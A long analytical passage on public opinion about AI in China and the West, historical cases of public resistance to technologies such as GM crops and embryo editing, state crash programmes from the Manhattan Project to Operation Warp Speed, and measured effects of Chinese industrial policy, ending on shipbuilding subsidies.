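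In Ipsos' 2024 survey, 83 percent of respondents in China and 39 percent in the United States agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. According to Stanford HAI, agreement rose between 2022 and 2025 by nine percentage points in China, 12 in Germany and ten in France. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in the 2026 survey, Asians and Latin Americans were still more optimistic, while people in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous.

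Attitudes to AI vary widely among democracies, so these surveys do not show a simple divide between democracies and autocracies. Brazilians use AI at work as often as Chinese people do, and Indians and South Koreans worry about it far less than Americans do. Income explains some of the pattern, but it does not explain South Korea, which is rich. Experience probably explains some of it too. In each of the four countries where Edelman could make the comparison, people whom AI had helped to understand complex ideas were 36 to 45 points more likely to trust it than people who had noticed no effect. Useful experience may build trust, but trust may also lead people to use AI, so a correlation between approval and use does not show which came first.

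Americans have grown more worried about AI while their companies have led the field. In June 2026, 52 percent of 3,488 American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and only 9 percent were more excited than concerned, according to Pew Research Center (2026). In 2021, 37 percent were more concerned. A country can therefore lead in AI research even when its public is uneasy about AI, though the United States might have moved faster had its public been less worried.

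One reason is that the people who build a technology may not share the public's view of it. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* (2026) reports that 73 percent of American experts, the group from which laboratories hire, expected AI to be good for jobs, compared with 23 percent of the public.

### How far to believe the Chinese answers

Trust in AI in China may be lower than 87 percent, partly because of who answers online surveys. About a fifth of China's population is not online. If only half of those people trusted AI, the national figure would be about 80 percent. Online panels also miss many internet users. Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, set quotas to make their Chinese sample resemble the country's internet users, but the sample was still younger and better educated than those users. Ipsos warns that its samples in China and India are more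 urban, educated and affluent than the population.

Another problem is that some respondents agree with whatever the questionnaire puts to them. Edelman asked whether people felt that generative AI was "being forced upon me whether I want it or not". Among Americans who trusted AI, 48 percent agreed, compared with 85 percent of Chinese people who trusted it. Perhaps most Chinese people really do trust a technology that they feel they cannot refuse, in which case their trust does not show willing acceptance, or perhaps many respondents tend to say yes. The share of Chinese respondents who trusted a given source to tell the truth about generative AI also varied little, from 83 percent for chief executives to 88 percent for friends and family. Among Americans, it ranged from 27 to 71 percent.

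High ratings extend beyond AI. Edelman (2026) puts average trust in business, government, media and non-governmental organisations at 80 percent in China and 74 percent in India, compared with 47 percent in the United States and 44 percent in Germany. In its AI survey, Edelman did not ask Chinese respondents whether they trusted government leaders to tell the truth about AI.

That omission points to the most serious doubt, which is that people in China may fear the consequences of a disloyal answer. Political scientists test for this with a *list experiment*. They randomly assign respondents to two groups, one that sees three harmless statements and one that sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as support for the country's leader. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion on any particular one. If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements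 on average and the second with 2.5, the difference of 0.7 implies that about 70 percent agree with the sensitive statement.

For *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Carter, Carter and Schick ran two surveys in 2020 with about 2,000 people each. About 94 percent supported Xi Jinping's leadership when asked directly, compared with 65 to 70 percent under the list method. Agreement that China's system of government was the best was 85 to 89 percent when people were asked directly and just over 50 percent under the list method. On average, direct answers overstated support by 28.5 percentage points. The researchers think even the lower figures are too high, because some respondents may worry about online surveillance whatever the format.

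Others have found smaller gaps. Nicholson and Huang's 2018 survey put trust in the central government at 90.4 percent when people were asked directly and 76.7 percent in a list experiment. The margin of error on the list estimate runs from 56 to 97 percent, which includes the direct figure. Nicholson and Huang also describe a list experiment by Wenfang Tang, part of a face-to-face national survey in 2012–13, that found a gap of only four points, and two online studies that found gaps of 25 and 28 points. List experiments are a crude measure, and interviewers sometimes see people count the items on their fingers, which reveals their answers.

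None of these experiments asked about AI, and expressing doubt about a chatbot is much less risky than expressing doubt about Xi, but their results allow a rough calculation. If Chinese respondents overstated their trust in AI by the full 28.5 points, the true figure would be about 58 percent, still far above America's 32. The same correction would cut the share of Chinese respondents who "embrace" AI from 54 percent to about 26, only nine points above the American figure. A biased sample could account for some of the remaining difference.

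The two sources of error may also compound each other. *The shadow of social desirability bias* (Li, Lü and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies of who conceals opinions in China. Better-educated, richer and urban people are less likely to refuse a sensitive question but more likely to answer it falsely. Online panels over-represent these groups. Li and colleagues also show that correlations are unreliable when people misreport their views. In a direct survey, expanded social welfare was associated with greater trust in local officials, but in a list experiment the association disappeared or reversed. Direct questions about why Chinese people like AI could produce similarly misleading correlations.

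Approval can also depend on what people know. *Knowing is disturbing* describes a survey experiment in China, supported by 50 interviews, in which some participants read about digital surveillance and censorship. Their negative emotions rose slightly and their positive emotions fell sharply. The experiment concerned political control, not AI in general, but it suggests that people in China view digital technology favourably partly because they hear little about its less attractive uses.

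### Genetically modified crops

Chinese people sometimes tell pollsters that they dislike a technology their government supports. In 2008, China's cabinet approved a programme worth about 24 billion yuan ($3.5 billion) to develop genetically modified (GM) crops and livestock. The following year, the Ministry of Agriculture issued safety certificates for two kinds of insect-resistant rice and for a maize containing an enzyme that helps pigs absorb phosphorus. In trials described by Huang, Hu, Rozelle and Pray in *Science* in 2005, farmers used about 80 percent less pesticide on the rice and harvested 6 to 9 percent more.

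Farmers never got to plant the rice commercially, even though the ministry renewed its safety certificates after they expired in 2014. Seed companies also needed approval for each variety, and officials did not grant it. Meanwhile, the public had turned hostile. In 2012 it emerged that researchers had fed GM "golden rice", which contains a source of vitamin A, to children in Hunan province without properly informing their parents. The government dismissed several of the people responsible, but the episode confirmed many critics' suspicions.

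Kai Cui and Sharon Shoemaker measured attitudes to GM food in a nationwide survey of 2,063 Chinese consumers, published in 2018. They found that 46.7 percent had a negative view of GM food, 41.4 percent were neutral and 11.9 percent were positive. Nearly 14 percent thought the technology was a form of bioterrorism aimed at China. Only 11.7 percent trusted the government on the subject and 23.2 percent trusted scientists, even though the agriculture ministry and most scientists supported GM food. These answers suggest that the Chinese public does not accept every risk the state recommends, and that fear of seeming disloyal does not always keep people from giving unwelcome opinions, at least about food.

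Research continued regardless. In a December 2013 speech, Xi told officials to be bold in researching GM crops and cautious in promoting them, which is roughly what happened. By 2019, according to Jon Cohen in *Science*, China was publishing twice as many papers on gene editing in agriculture as the United States. In 2017 the state-owned ChemChina bought the Swiss seed and pesticide company Syngenta for $43 billion, so China owned one of the world's leading developers of GM seed while its own farmers could not legally grow GM rice, maize or soybeans.

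Public distrust is a plausible reason for the delay, but officials had others. In the same speech, Xi warned against letting foreign companies dominate the GM seed market, a danger that buying Syngenta reduced. The government also had little need for more maize while its stores were full. The restriction applied to crops grown in China for food and feed, where the public was most suspicious and foreign control of seed would have mattered most. Other uses of GM crops were allowed. Chinese farmers had grown GM cotton since 1997, and China imported tens of millions of tonnes of GM soybeans a year for oil and animal feed.

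The policy changed when the need for grain became urgent. Maize prices jumped in 2020 and imports reached a record 28 million tonnes in 2021, the year that trial planting of GM maize and soybeans began. In late 2023, about 14 years after the first certificates, the ministry gave the first commercial approvals, to 37 maize and 14 soybean varieties, and licensed 26 companies to produce or sell the seed. GM maize covered less than 1 percent of China's maize land that year. It has spread since, but in 2025 it was still a minority of the maize crop. The government started with crops that mostly feed animals or go to processors, and in 2025 it had still not opened rice, the national staple, to commercial planting.

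In Europe, the same distrust had a different effect, and it affected research as well as cultivation. The European Union stopped approving new GM crops from 1998 to 2004, and in 2015 it allowed member states to ban their cultivation, which 17 did nationwide. The only GM crop that European farmers grow commercially is an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced that it would move its plant science headquarters to North Carolina and stop developing crops solely for the European market, citing the lack of acceptance among consumers, farmers and politicians.

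The contrast probably reflects who funded the research. A company develops seed that it expects to sell, so a hostile market discourages research as well as planting. China's programme was publicly funded and could continue without customers. That kept Chinese scientists near the frontier, but the country did not benefit from using what they had made.

A technology can still spread despite public distrust. In a Pew survey published in 2020, 38 percent of Americans called GM foods unsafe and 27 percent called them safe. American farmers began planting GM maize and soybeans in 1996, before most people had an opinion, and now use GM seed on more than 90 percent of the land under each crop. Public attitudes have more effect when they form before a technology has many users.

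### Edited embryos and stem cells

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to protect them from HIV by disabling CCR5, the gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. Their father had HIV, but an established method of treating sperm could have prevented him from infecting them. The girls were therefore exposed to the risks of an untested procedure for little medical benefit, and changes made in an embryo can also pass to later generations.

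The reaction inside China to He Jiankui's experiment makes it hard to maintain, as observers abroad did, that the case proved China tolerates experiments other countries would not. More than 100 Chinese scientists signed a letter within about a day calling the experiment crazy, his university dismissed him, and investigators in Guangdong province concluded that he had evaded supervision. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. It also found that he and his colleagues had forged ethics documents.

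The authorities had to charge He Jiankui with practising medicine without a licence because China had no criminal law against what he had done. Its 2003 guidelines forbade implanting research embryos but carried no serious penalty. Since March 2021, China's criminal law has made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. National rules on ethics review followed in 2023, and guidelines on human genome editing in 2024 ruled out clinical use of edited embryos. In the United States, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration since late 2015 from considering applications for trials using edited embryos, which has a similar effect.

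Public opinion does little to explain the Chinese rules. A Sun Yat-sen University survey, made public shortly before He's announcement, found that most respondents were willing to accept gene editing to treat or prevent disease. Scientists and officials led the condemnation of his work, partly out of concern for the reputation of Chinese science abroad. Neither country stopped laboratory research on embryos or gene editing in patients that produces no heritable changes. The restrictions fell almost entirely on the clinical use of heritable editing. Before 2018, the weakness of China's rules, more than public tolerance of risk, had left room for a scientist willing to break them.

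The American dispute over embryonic stem cells affected an earlier stage, laboratory research. These cells can develop into any tissue in the body, and at the time scientists could obtain them only by destroying a human embryo. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on cell lines that already existed. Private and state funding remained legal, and President Barack Obama lifted the limit in 2009. The objection was moral and came mainly from religious conservatives. It had little to do with tolerance of physical harm, so the case is better evidence on whether public values can slow research than on whether fear can.

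In *Growing Stem Cells*, Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern (2012) estimated how much the limit reduced American research. They tracked later papers that cited the field's founding discoveries and compared American with foreign output, using other areas of biology to account for general changes in each country's publishing. After the 2001 decision, American research on human embryonic stem cells was 35 to 40 percent below the level this comparison predicted.

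The drop was concentrated between 2001 and 2003, and the United States then recovered much of the ground while the limit was still in force. Researchers at elite universities and those with foreign collaborators drove the recovery, because they could find other money or work with unrestricted colleagues more easily than scientists at weaker institutions could. Public opinion was also divided. In 2004 Californians voted to borrow $3 billion for stem-cell research, which helped the field recover from a limit that other people's attitudes had brought about.

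The estimate measures America's share of the work, not the world's progress. Scientists in Britain, Israel and elsewhere carried on, and some American projects continued under foreign partners. The moral objection also changed the direction of the work. Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University has said that seeing an embryo through a microscope made him think of his daughters and look for a way to avoid using embryos. In 2006 his laboratory turned adult mouse cells into cells that behave much like embryonic stem cells, and he later shared a Nobel Prize. Because discomfort with embryos helped to inspire one of the field's largest advances, it is hard to say that it slowed the field as a whole.

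### Robotaxis and data centres

Lee predicted that Chinese firms would pull ahead in self-driving vehicles while American objections held up testing. But people in China have also objected. In 2024 taxi drivers and a taxi company in Wuhan petitioned the authorities to restrict the Chinese search company Baidu's driverless taxis, which were undercutting their fares. The complaints spread widely on Chinese social media, but the cars stayed on the road. Baidu reported about 900,000 rides worldwide in the second quarter of 2024 and 2.2 million a year later.

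American objections did not have the effect that Lee expected either. California suspended the permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and the business never recovered, whereas organised opposition from thousands of drivers changed little in Wuhan. But the American public's greater anxiety had not put American robotaxis behind by April 2025. Cruise's rival Waymo kept its permits and was by then providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week. That is over 3 million a quarter, more than Baidu provided in the same period, although other Chinese companies also run robotaxis.

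Local opposition to data centres in the United States may matter more to frontier AI because it concerns a physical input. Residents complain about electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of farmland, and a planning board can refuse a permit even if the federal government supports the project. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, found that local opposition blocked $18 billion worth of projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. According to Ipsos, Republicans are more likely than Democrats to support building data centres, but even Republicans are more likely to oppose it than to support it.

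Many of these complaints would be the same if the buildings housed ordinary web servers. Someone who objects to a turbine near their home may be happy to use a chatbot, so opposition to data centres is a poor measure of how risky people think AI is, though it can still slow the work.

Texas, which had been among the easiest places to build data centres, paused grid approvals for them in 2026. Public attitudes are only one possible cause. By late 2025 large customers, most of them data centres, had asked the state's main grid operator for more than 200 gigawatts, over twice the highest demand the grid had ever met. Many of those requests were speculative, and an operator would have good reason to pause to sort through them whatever the public thought of AI.

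The model of researchers and compute used earlier gives a rough estimate of the likely effect on research. If opposition left a country's laboratories with 10 percent less compute than planned, research effort would be about 5 percent lower, assuming equal weights on the two inputs and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Because the same chips can usually train a model or run one, a company can protect its research by giving customers less compute, and customers would then feel the shortage first.

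A company that loses a vote in one county can apply in the next or build abroad, which is often easier than winning approval in the first county, though it adds several months and some cost. The damage grows when many places refuse at once, or when a state with a large share of the planned sites closes its queue. Chinese developers face less local resistance and have more electricity, but the United States has between five and 16 times as much compute, so American developers could lose many planning votes and still be ahead.

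## Case histories of state crash programmes

The Manhattan Project, the US programme to build the first atomic bombs, is the usual example of a state successfully directing the development of a technology. It also shows that a national government that badly wants a technology can override local objections. In 1942 and 1943 the US Army evicted thousands of people from land in Tennessee and Washington State to build plants whose purpose it would not disclose. Those plants made the material for the bombs.

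A *crash programme* concentrates money and people on one technical goal against a deadline. The table compares four that reached their goals with four cases in which a state got much less than it wanted. Apollo landed Americans on the Moon, the Human Genome Project sequenced human DNA, and Operation Warp Speed was the American drive for a covid-19 vaccine. The Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko replaced genetics with his own theories, with Stalin's backing. The Soviet government later told its computer industry to copy IBM. Japan's Fifth Generation project tried to build computers that could reason. The American "war on cancer" began with the National Cancer Act of 1971.

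| Programme | Precise goal? | Main science known at the start? | Customer | Rough cost (2008 dollars) | Could critics speak? | Rival routes inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | Yes | Mostly | Army | $22 billion | Only insiders | Yes |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | Yes | Mostly | NASA | $98 billion | Yes | While planning |
| Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | Yes | Mostly | Researchers | $4 billion | Yes | Little, but a private rival |
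| Operation Warp Speed, 2020–21 | Yes | Mostly | Federal government | $15 billion by the end of 2020 | Yes | Yes |
| Lysenko's biology, 1948–64 | Partly | Yes, but rejected | State farms | Unknown | No | No |
| Copying IBM, from 1969 | Yes | Yes | State enterprises | Unknown | Until the decision | No |
| Fifth Generation, 1982–92 | Partly | No | Computer companies | $0.6 billion | Yes | Little |
| War on cancer, from 1971 | No | No | Doctors and patients | $6 billion in three years | Yes | Yes |

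The amount spent does not distinguish the successful programmes from the disappointing ones. The Human Genome Project cost less than the first three years of the war on cancer.

### Goals and customers

The Manhattan Project had to produce a bomb, and Apollo had to land people on the Moon and bring them back, so anyone could tell whether they had succeeded. A 2009 Congressional Research Service report, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, contrasts them with American energy research after the oil embargo of 1973. Energy officials wanted a range of fuels, commercially viable technologies and less environmental damage, and those goals sometimes conflicted. The government spent $118 billion on this research over 35 years, more than it spent on Apollo, but most observers consider it less successful.

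The government was also the customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket, so neither had to make a profit. A new fuel has to compete with oil, whose price its developers cannot control. Congress set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to support plants that industry considered too risky. Oil prices then fell, the Reagan administration gave the corporation little support, and it closed in 1986.

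Japan's Fifth Generation project also lacked a customer. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) brought eight computer companies together to build machines based on logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. By 1992 the researchers had built machines that drew inferences at roughly the planned speed. Few people wanted them, because ordinary computers had become fast and cheap enough to run similar programs. MITI gave the software away. It had done better between 1976 and 1980 with a project on making advanced chips, for which the companies already had a market.

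The war on cancer had the vaguest goal. In 1971 President Richard Nixon wanted to turn the "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon" on cancer (Kantor and Whalley, *Moonshot*, 2023). But cancer is many diseases, and nobody then knew what turned a healthy cell into a tumour. The age-adjusted US cancer death rate rose from about 199 per 100,000 people in 1975 to 215 in 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke. Federal money did pay for basic discoveries, including the 1976 finding that normal cells contain genes that can cause cancer when they mutate. Drugs based on this work reached patients more than 20 years later.

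A programme with a precise goal can still miss its deadline. Operation Warp Speed's managers aimed to have 300 million vaccine doses by January 2021, but they had distributed fewer than 15 million by the end of December 2020. The programme still counts as a success, because regulators authorised the first vaccine less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. But about a fifth of Americans never took a dose, and money for research and factories could do little to change that.

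### Known science and rival routes

The Manhattan Project relied on physics that scientists had mostly worked out by the time the Army took charge. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, the wartime agency that ran American civilian research for the military, spent $19 million on atomic research before it handed the work over in May 1943. This was under 1 percent of the project's eventual cost of $2.2 billion, most of which went on building and running plants. Although the physics was largely known, the project cost almost fifteen times its original estimate of about $148 million.

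OSRD's managers did not know which method of making bomb material would work on a large scale. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how the managers backed five methods at once and proposed pilot plants for all of them before any had been proven. They soon dropped two. Warp Speed's managers used the same strategy, backing six vaccines based on three technologies and paying for factories before the trials had finished.

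Trying several routes works best when each has a reasonable chance. If five independent methods each have a 40 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 percent. If each has only a 5 percent chance, the figure falls to 23 percent, and it takes about 50 methods to reach 92 percent. Adding more methods doesn't help if they all depend on the same mistaken theory.

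The wartime search for a malaria drug was much less likely to succeed than the atomic bomb project. OSRD's medical committee supported tests of more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people, and over 100 firms and institutions took part. The search produced chloroquine, which became a very important drug after the war but arrived too late for the troops. They took atabrine, a prewar German drug, after researchers showed it was safe and General Douglas MacArthur in effect ordered his men to use it.

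OSRD also tried both to synthesise penicillin and to produce it from mould. Chemists promised to synthesise it within months and failed, while companies growing the mould raised monthly output from 117.5 billion units in June 1944 to nearly 650 billion a year later. At about a million units per patient, that was enough to treat 650,000 people a month. The prospect of a synthetic version may have made companies slower to build plants for the natural one, but chemists used what they had learned from the failed attempt to develop new penicillins in the 1950s.

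### Critics and competition

Lysenko claimed that plants could pass on traits acquired from their environment, and he promised to increase harvests quickly. In August 1948 he told a meeting of the Soviet agricultural academy that the Party's Central Committee had approved his report. The state then banned genetics, and by a common estimate about 3,000 biologists lost their posts. The plant geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, Lysenko's most prominent opponent, had already died in prison in 1943. The ban lasted until the mid-1960s and held back Soviet biology while scientists elsewhere discovered the structure of DNA and deciphered its code.

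Soviet physicists escaped a similar purge. Party officials planned a conference in 1949 to condemn relativity and quantum mechanics, but by one widely told account they cancelled it because the leaders of the atomic bomb project warned that the bomb depended on those theories. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August, with help from stolen American designs. The same government therefore directed one science successfully while it wrecked another, probably because a failed bomb test would have exposed a false theory at once, while a bad harvest could always be explained in other ways.

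Secrecy can stop colleagues from correcting each other. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people but achieved less than its size would suggest, partly because its institutes could not freely share what they learned.

The Manhattan Project was secret too, and congressional leaders funded it while they "remained completely in the dark", in the words of the general who ran it. Scientists inside it could still object. When OSRD's leaders disagreed about whether atomic research had any military use, they asked a committee of physicists who were not deeply involved to review it. Apollo's engineers also argued openly. In 1961 John Houbolt of NASA went over his superiors' heads to push for landing a small separate craft on the Moon, and NASA adopted the idea the following year.

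Critics improved the Human Genome Project before it began. The biologist Bruce Alberts, who had warned against large projects in biology, chaired the expert panel that reported on the proposal in 1988. The panel recommended mapping the genome, studying simpler organisms and developing cheaper methods before doing most of the sequencing.

In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter and a maker of sequencing machines announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the human genome in three years for about $300 million. Within months the leaders of the public Human Genome Project moved their finishing date from 2005 to 2003, and they later promised a rough draft by 2000. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000. Falling costs would have helped the public project anyway, but the timing suggests that Celera sped it up. The competition was uneven because the public project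 released its data daily and Celera used them. The economist Heidi Williams later estimated that Celera's restrictions on its own data reduced subsequent research and product development on the affected genes by 20 to 30 percent.

The Soviet government removed competition in 1969 when it chose to base a single family of computers on IBM's System/360, released in 1964. Sergei Lebedev, who had designed the country's best machines, opposed the plan. Its supporters reasonably argued that compatible computers could run IBM's large library of programs. The plan worked in the narrow sense that Soviet and East European factories made thousands of the machines. But the first ones appeared in the early 1970s, after IBM had replaced the System/360 with a newer series, and the copies remained years behind.

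Rivalry inside a programme helps only if someone can settle it. The Soviet Union approved its own Moon landing in 1964, with a precise goal, known physics and the state as the customer. The leading rocket designers, Sergei Korolev, Vladimir Chelomei and Valentin Glushko, competed for money, and Korolev and Glushko could not agree on a fuel. Korolev's bureau ended up with 30 smaller engines on the first stage of its rocket and never tested the complete stage on the ground. All four of the rocket's launches, between 1969 and 1972, failed. The centralised Soviet state thus lost to the United States, where private contractors employed 90 percent of the people working on NASA's programmes in 1965.

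### Effects on the rest of the economy

A programme can reach its goal without making the country's other industries more inventive. Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, tested this for the space race. NASA gave contracts to companies already good at relevant work, which might have grown anyway. Kantor and Whalley therefore used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to define the skills a space programme needed, and American patents from before 1958 to find the counties and industries that already had them. They followed manufacturing in large urban counties from 1947 to 1992 and compared places with and without these skills before and after the race began.

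Industries with the right skills for Apollo grew by 35 to 50 percent more than others in employment, capital and value added, according to *Technological spillovers* (American Economic Association, 2025), an interview with both economists. Nearby industries did not benefit, and the industries that grew did not become much more productive. Each dollar of spending raised local output by about 30 cents, compared with 60 to 80 cents for ordinary government spending, according to a Florida State University summary (2026). Kantor's explanation is that Apollo combined and sped up existing ideas but produced little new knowledge.

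The size of the estimate depends heavily on the method. In the 2023 version, Kantor and Whalley put the gain at $1.60 per dollar, compared with about $1.80 for other spending. Neither version therefore shows a larger gain from space research than from ordinary spending. The design also misses benefits that reached every county. By a common estimate, the Apollo guidance computer used about 60 percent of the integrated circuits made in the United States in 1963. If those orders made chips cheaper for everyone, comparing counties would not show it. The 2023 paper also omits spending at universities and NASA's own centres, and so treats its spillover estimates as lower bounds.

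Unlike Apollo, the wartime US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) spread its money over dozens of problems. It spent $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts, which led to nearly 8,000 inventions and 3,000 patents. Gross and Sampat compared fields of invention within counties by the share of wartime patents that OSRD had funded. Those with higher shares patented more after the war, and the gap lasted until at least the 1970s. Ten states had received 90 percent of the money, and OSRD chose the strongest institutions, so some of the growth may have come anyway. But the heavily funded places had not been pulling ahead before the war.

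Government research money could also crowd out private research by hiring the same scientists. *The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) tested this with data on industries in OECD countries and on French firms. Governments may favour industries that are already growing, so the study predicted changes in each industry's defence research from changes in the national total, holding the industry's share fixed. The national total mostly follows wars and threats, not an industry's prospects. A 10 percent increase in government-funded research led firms to spend about 4 to 6 percent more of their own money on research, and the extra research raised productivity. Firms in the same industry in other countries also did more research, so defence money speeds up progress abroad as well as at home and gives the country that spends it a smaller lead than its budget suggests.

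A programme's effects can reverse over time. In *Industrial clusters in the long run*, Heblich, Seror and colleagues studied factories that the Soviet Union helped China build in the 1950s, whose sites depended partly on which airbases were nearby. Counties with these plants were 80 percent more productive than similar counties in 1982 but 20 percent less productive by 2010. By contrast, Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia (2022) found in *The Long-Run Effects of R&D Place-Based Policies* that the Soviet Union's own "science cities" for military and space research are still more innovative and productive than places that were similar when the state founded the cities.

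### The programmes that left few records

Famous cases cannot show how often crash programmes succeed, and estimates based on them can be far off. Suppose governments start 100 programmes and 20 succeed. If every success gets a book but only one failure in ten does, there will be 20 books about successes and eight about failures. A reader who judged by the books would put the success rate at 71 percent, when it is actually 20 percent.

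Governments sometimes make the bias worse by hiding failures. Soviet officials denied for nearly 20 years that they had tried to land anyone on the Moon, and after the programme ended Glushko had the remaining rockets destroyed. Much of the history also comes from people who ran the successful programmes. Gross and Sampat rely on accounts by OSRD's leaders, and warn that those leaders had their own policy agendas.

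Famous failures are a skewed sample too. Lysenko is remembered because he did so much damage, while many weak programmes probably just ran out of money. The six questions in the table are also biased, because anyone who chooses them already knows which programmes worked. The Soviet Moon programme met the conditions on goal, science and customer and still failed, so those conditions may be necessary for a crash programme to succeed, but they are not sufficient.

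### Frontier models and new medicines

Training a frontier AI model resembles the wartime radar programme more than the atomic bomb project. Radar's principles were known, and engineers improved it step by step through more than 100 systems, with no single end point. The US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) put most of the work in one laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which grew to about 4,000 people. Its managers refused to divide the laboratory because the parts of the work depended on each other. AI developers also refine a known technique from one release to the next, and they cannot easily split one training run among dozens of institutions.

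A government with enough chips, electricity and engineers could therefore order a training run with ten times the compute of the last one and expect to get it, but it could not do the same for a model that does a scientist's job by a given date, because nobody knows how much compute or which new methods that would take. The Fifth Generation project shows the risk of a state choosing the method. Its planners bet on logic programming when few experts favoured neural networks, the technique behind today's models. A state trying to catch up in chips has a clear goal but, like Soviet computer makers, is chasing a leader that keeps advancing.

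Apollo also had no commercial competitor. In AI, private investors in the United States spent about twice Apollo's total inflation-adjusted cost in 2025 alone. AI companies already have paying customers and a strong reason to spend, so a state laboratory would compete with them for researchers and chips. A government could add more by supplying what companies cannot easily buy, such as permits and power lines, or by ordering systems that have no commercial market.

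In medicine, the right comparison depends on the stage of research. The search for a new target resembles the early war on cancer, because nobody can say in advance which discovery will matter. Once there is a good candidate, the state can pay for large trials, build factories before the results arrive and promise to buy the product. Warp Speed did all of this, and moved quickly because years of research on related coronaviruses had already shown which protein a vaccine should target. A similar programme for Alzheimer's disease would have to start at an earlier stage, since scientists still disagree about which molecules a drug should target.

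## Measured effects of China's technology policy

Crash programmes are rare in China's technology policy, which consists mostly of subsidies, tax relief, cheap loans and instructions spread across thousands of companies. Economists have evaluated this policy less often than its fame suggests. *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages* (Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau, 2026) describes systematic study of it as still "in its infancy". Most of the detailed evaluations cover shipyards and other manufacturers before 2019, and only a few concern AI.

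### From a national plan to a local subsidy

A policy usually begins as a few lines in a national document. The five-year plan names priority industries, and ministries follow with plans for individual sectors, some with numerical targets. An analyst told BioSpace that the push for biotechnology dates to a 2006 science plan. A shipbuilding plan from the same year set a goal of 15 million deadweight tons (a measure of how much ships can carry) a year by 2010 and 22 million by 2015. Provinces, cities and counties then write their own versions and find money to pay for them.

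Chinese officials can help a company with cash, land sold below the market price, or low-interest loans from state banks. The tax office charges a lower rate to firms that qualify as high-tech. Guidance funds use public money to buy shares in companies, and state investment through them grew more than fivefold between 2015 and 2020, according to Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*. Government bodies can also buy from favoured firms or set conditions for selling in China. When China invited bids for high-speed trains between 2004 and 2006, foreign manufacturers such as Siemens and Kawasaki had to work with Chinese partners, and by 2009 domestic companies had about 85 percent of the market. The state can also ban certain activities, as it did when it stopped new shipyards from opening after the financial crisis.

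Local officials want jobs, tax revenue and the approval of their superiors, so when Beijing names a priority industry, many places choose the same one. Zhejiang was the first province to call shipbuilding a pillar of its economy. Jiangsu soon followed and set up dedicated banks to lend to its yards. Twelve provinces called shipbuilding a pillar industry in their plans for 2006–2010, and sixteen did in their plans for 2011–2015.

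The economists Hanming Fang, Ming Li and Guangli Lu built a database of industrial policy documents from every level of government, described in VoxChina's *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*. They found that cities tend to support industries in which they already have some strength, and that they shift from offering cheap land to funding research and training as an industry matures. But many cities copy other cities' policies. According to SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, firms in these "follower" cities have lower revenues, profits and productivity, though some of that gap may exist because weaker cities are the ones that copy. Central goals reach companies through thousands of officials with aims of their own, and the usual result is too many factories.

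### Shipbuilding

Shipbuilding has the most complete evaluation because the data cover every stage of the policy. China built less than a tenth of the world's ships in 2000. Within a few years of the 2006 plan, it had overtaken Japan and South Korea, and it met both production goals several years early.

No public record of the subsidies exists, so Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, had to infer them. Using data on firms from 1998 to 2014, they estimated what it cost Chinese yards to build ships, expand and enter the business before and after the policy. If a yard's earlier costs would have justified building six ships at the market price, but it builds ten after 2006, the researchers infer that its costs fell and attribute the fall to subsidies. Anything else that lowered Chinese yards' costs at the same time would also look like a subsidy. To limit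 this problem, they also used other countries' yards for comparison where they could.

| Subsidy | Typical form | Estimated cost (billions of yuan, 2000 prices) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| For entering the industry | Cheap land | 431 | 69% |
| For building ships | Cheap steel, export credit, loans to buyers | 156 | 25% |
| For expanding a yard | Cheap long-term loans, tax relief on equipment | 37 | 6% |

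China's shipbuilding subsidies totaled 624 billion yuan, or about $91 billion. They raised investment in Chinese shipbuilding by 140 percent, the number of new yards by 120 percent and China's share of the world market by more than 40 percent. But every 100 yuan of subsidy added only 18 yuan to the lifetime profits of Chinese shipbuilders. Most of the money drew in small, inefficient yards, which stood idle when the market collapsed. Subsidies for building ships and expanding yards were much more effective at increasing sales, raising the industry's revenue by 153 yuan for every 100 yuan spent.

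After the financial crisis, the government issued a "White List" of shipyards to prioritise for support. Concentrating help on efficient yards cut the waste considerably, but officials still favoured state-owned yards over some of the most efficient ones. They also subsidised heavily in boom years, when expansion costs most. Barwick and her co-authors calculate that subsidies timed for slumps would have been nearly twice as effective at raising the industry's long-term profit.

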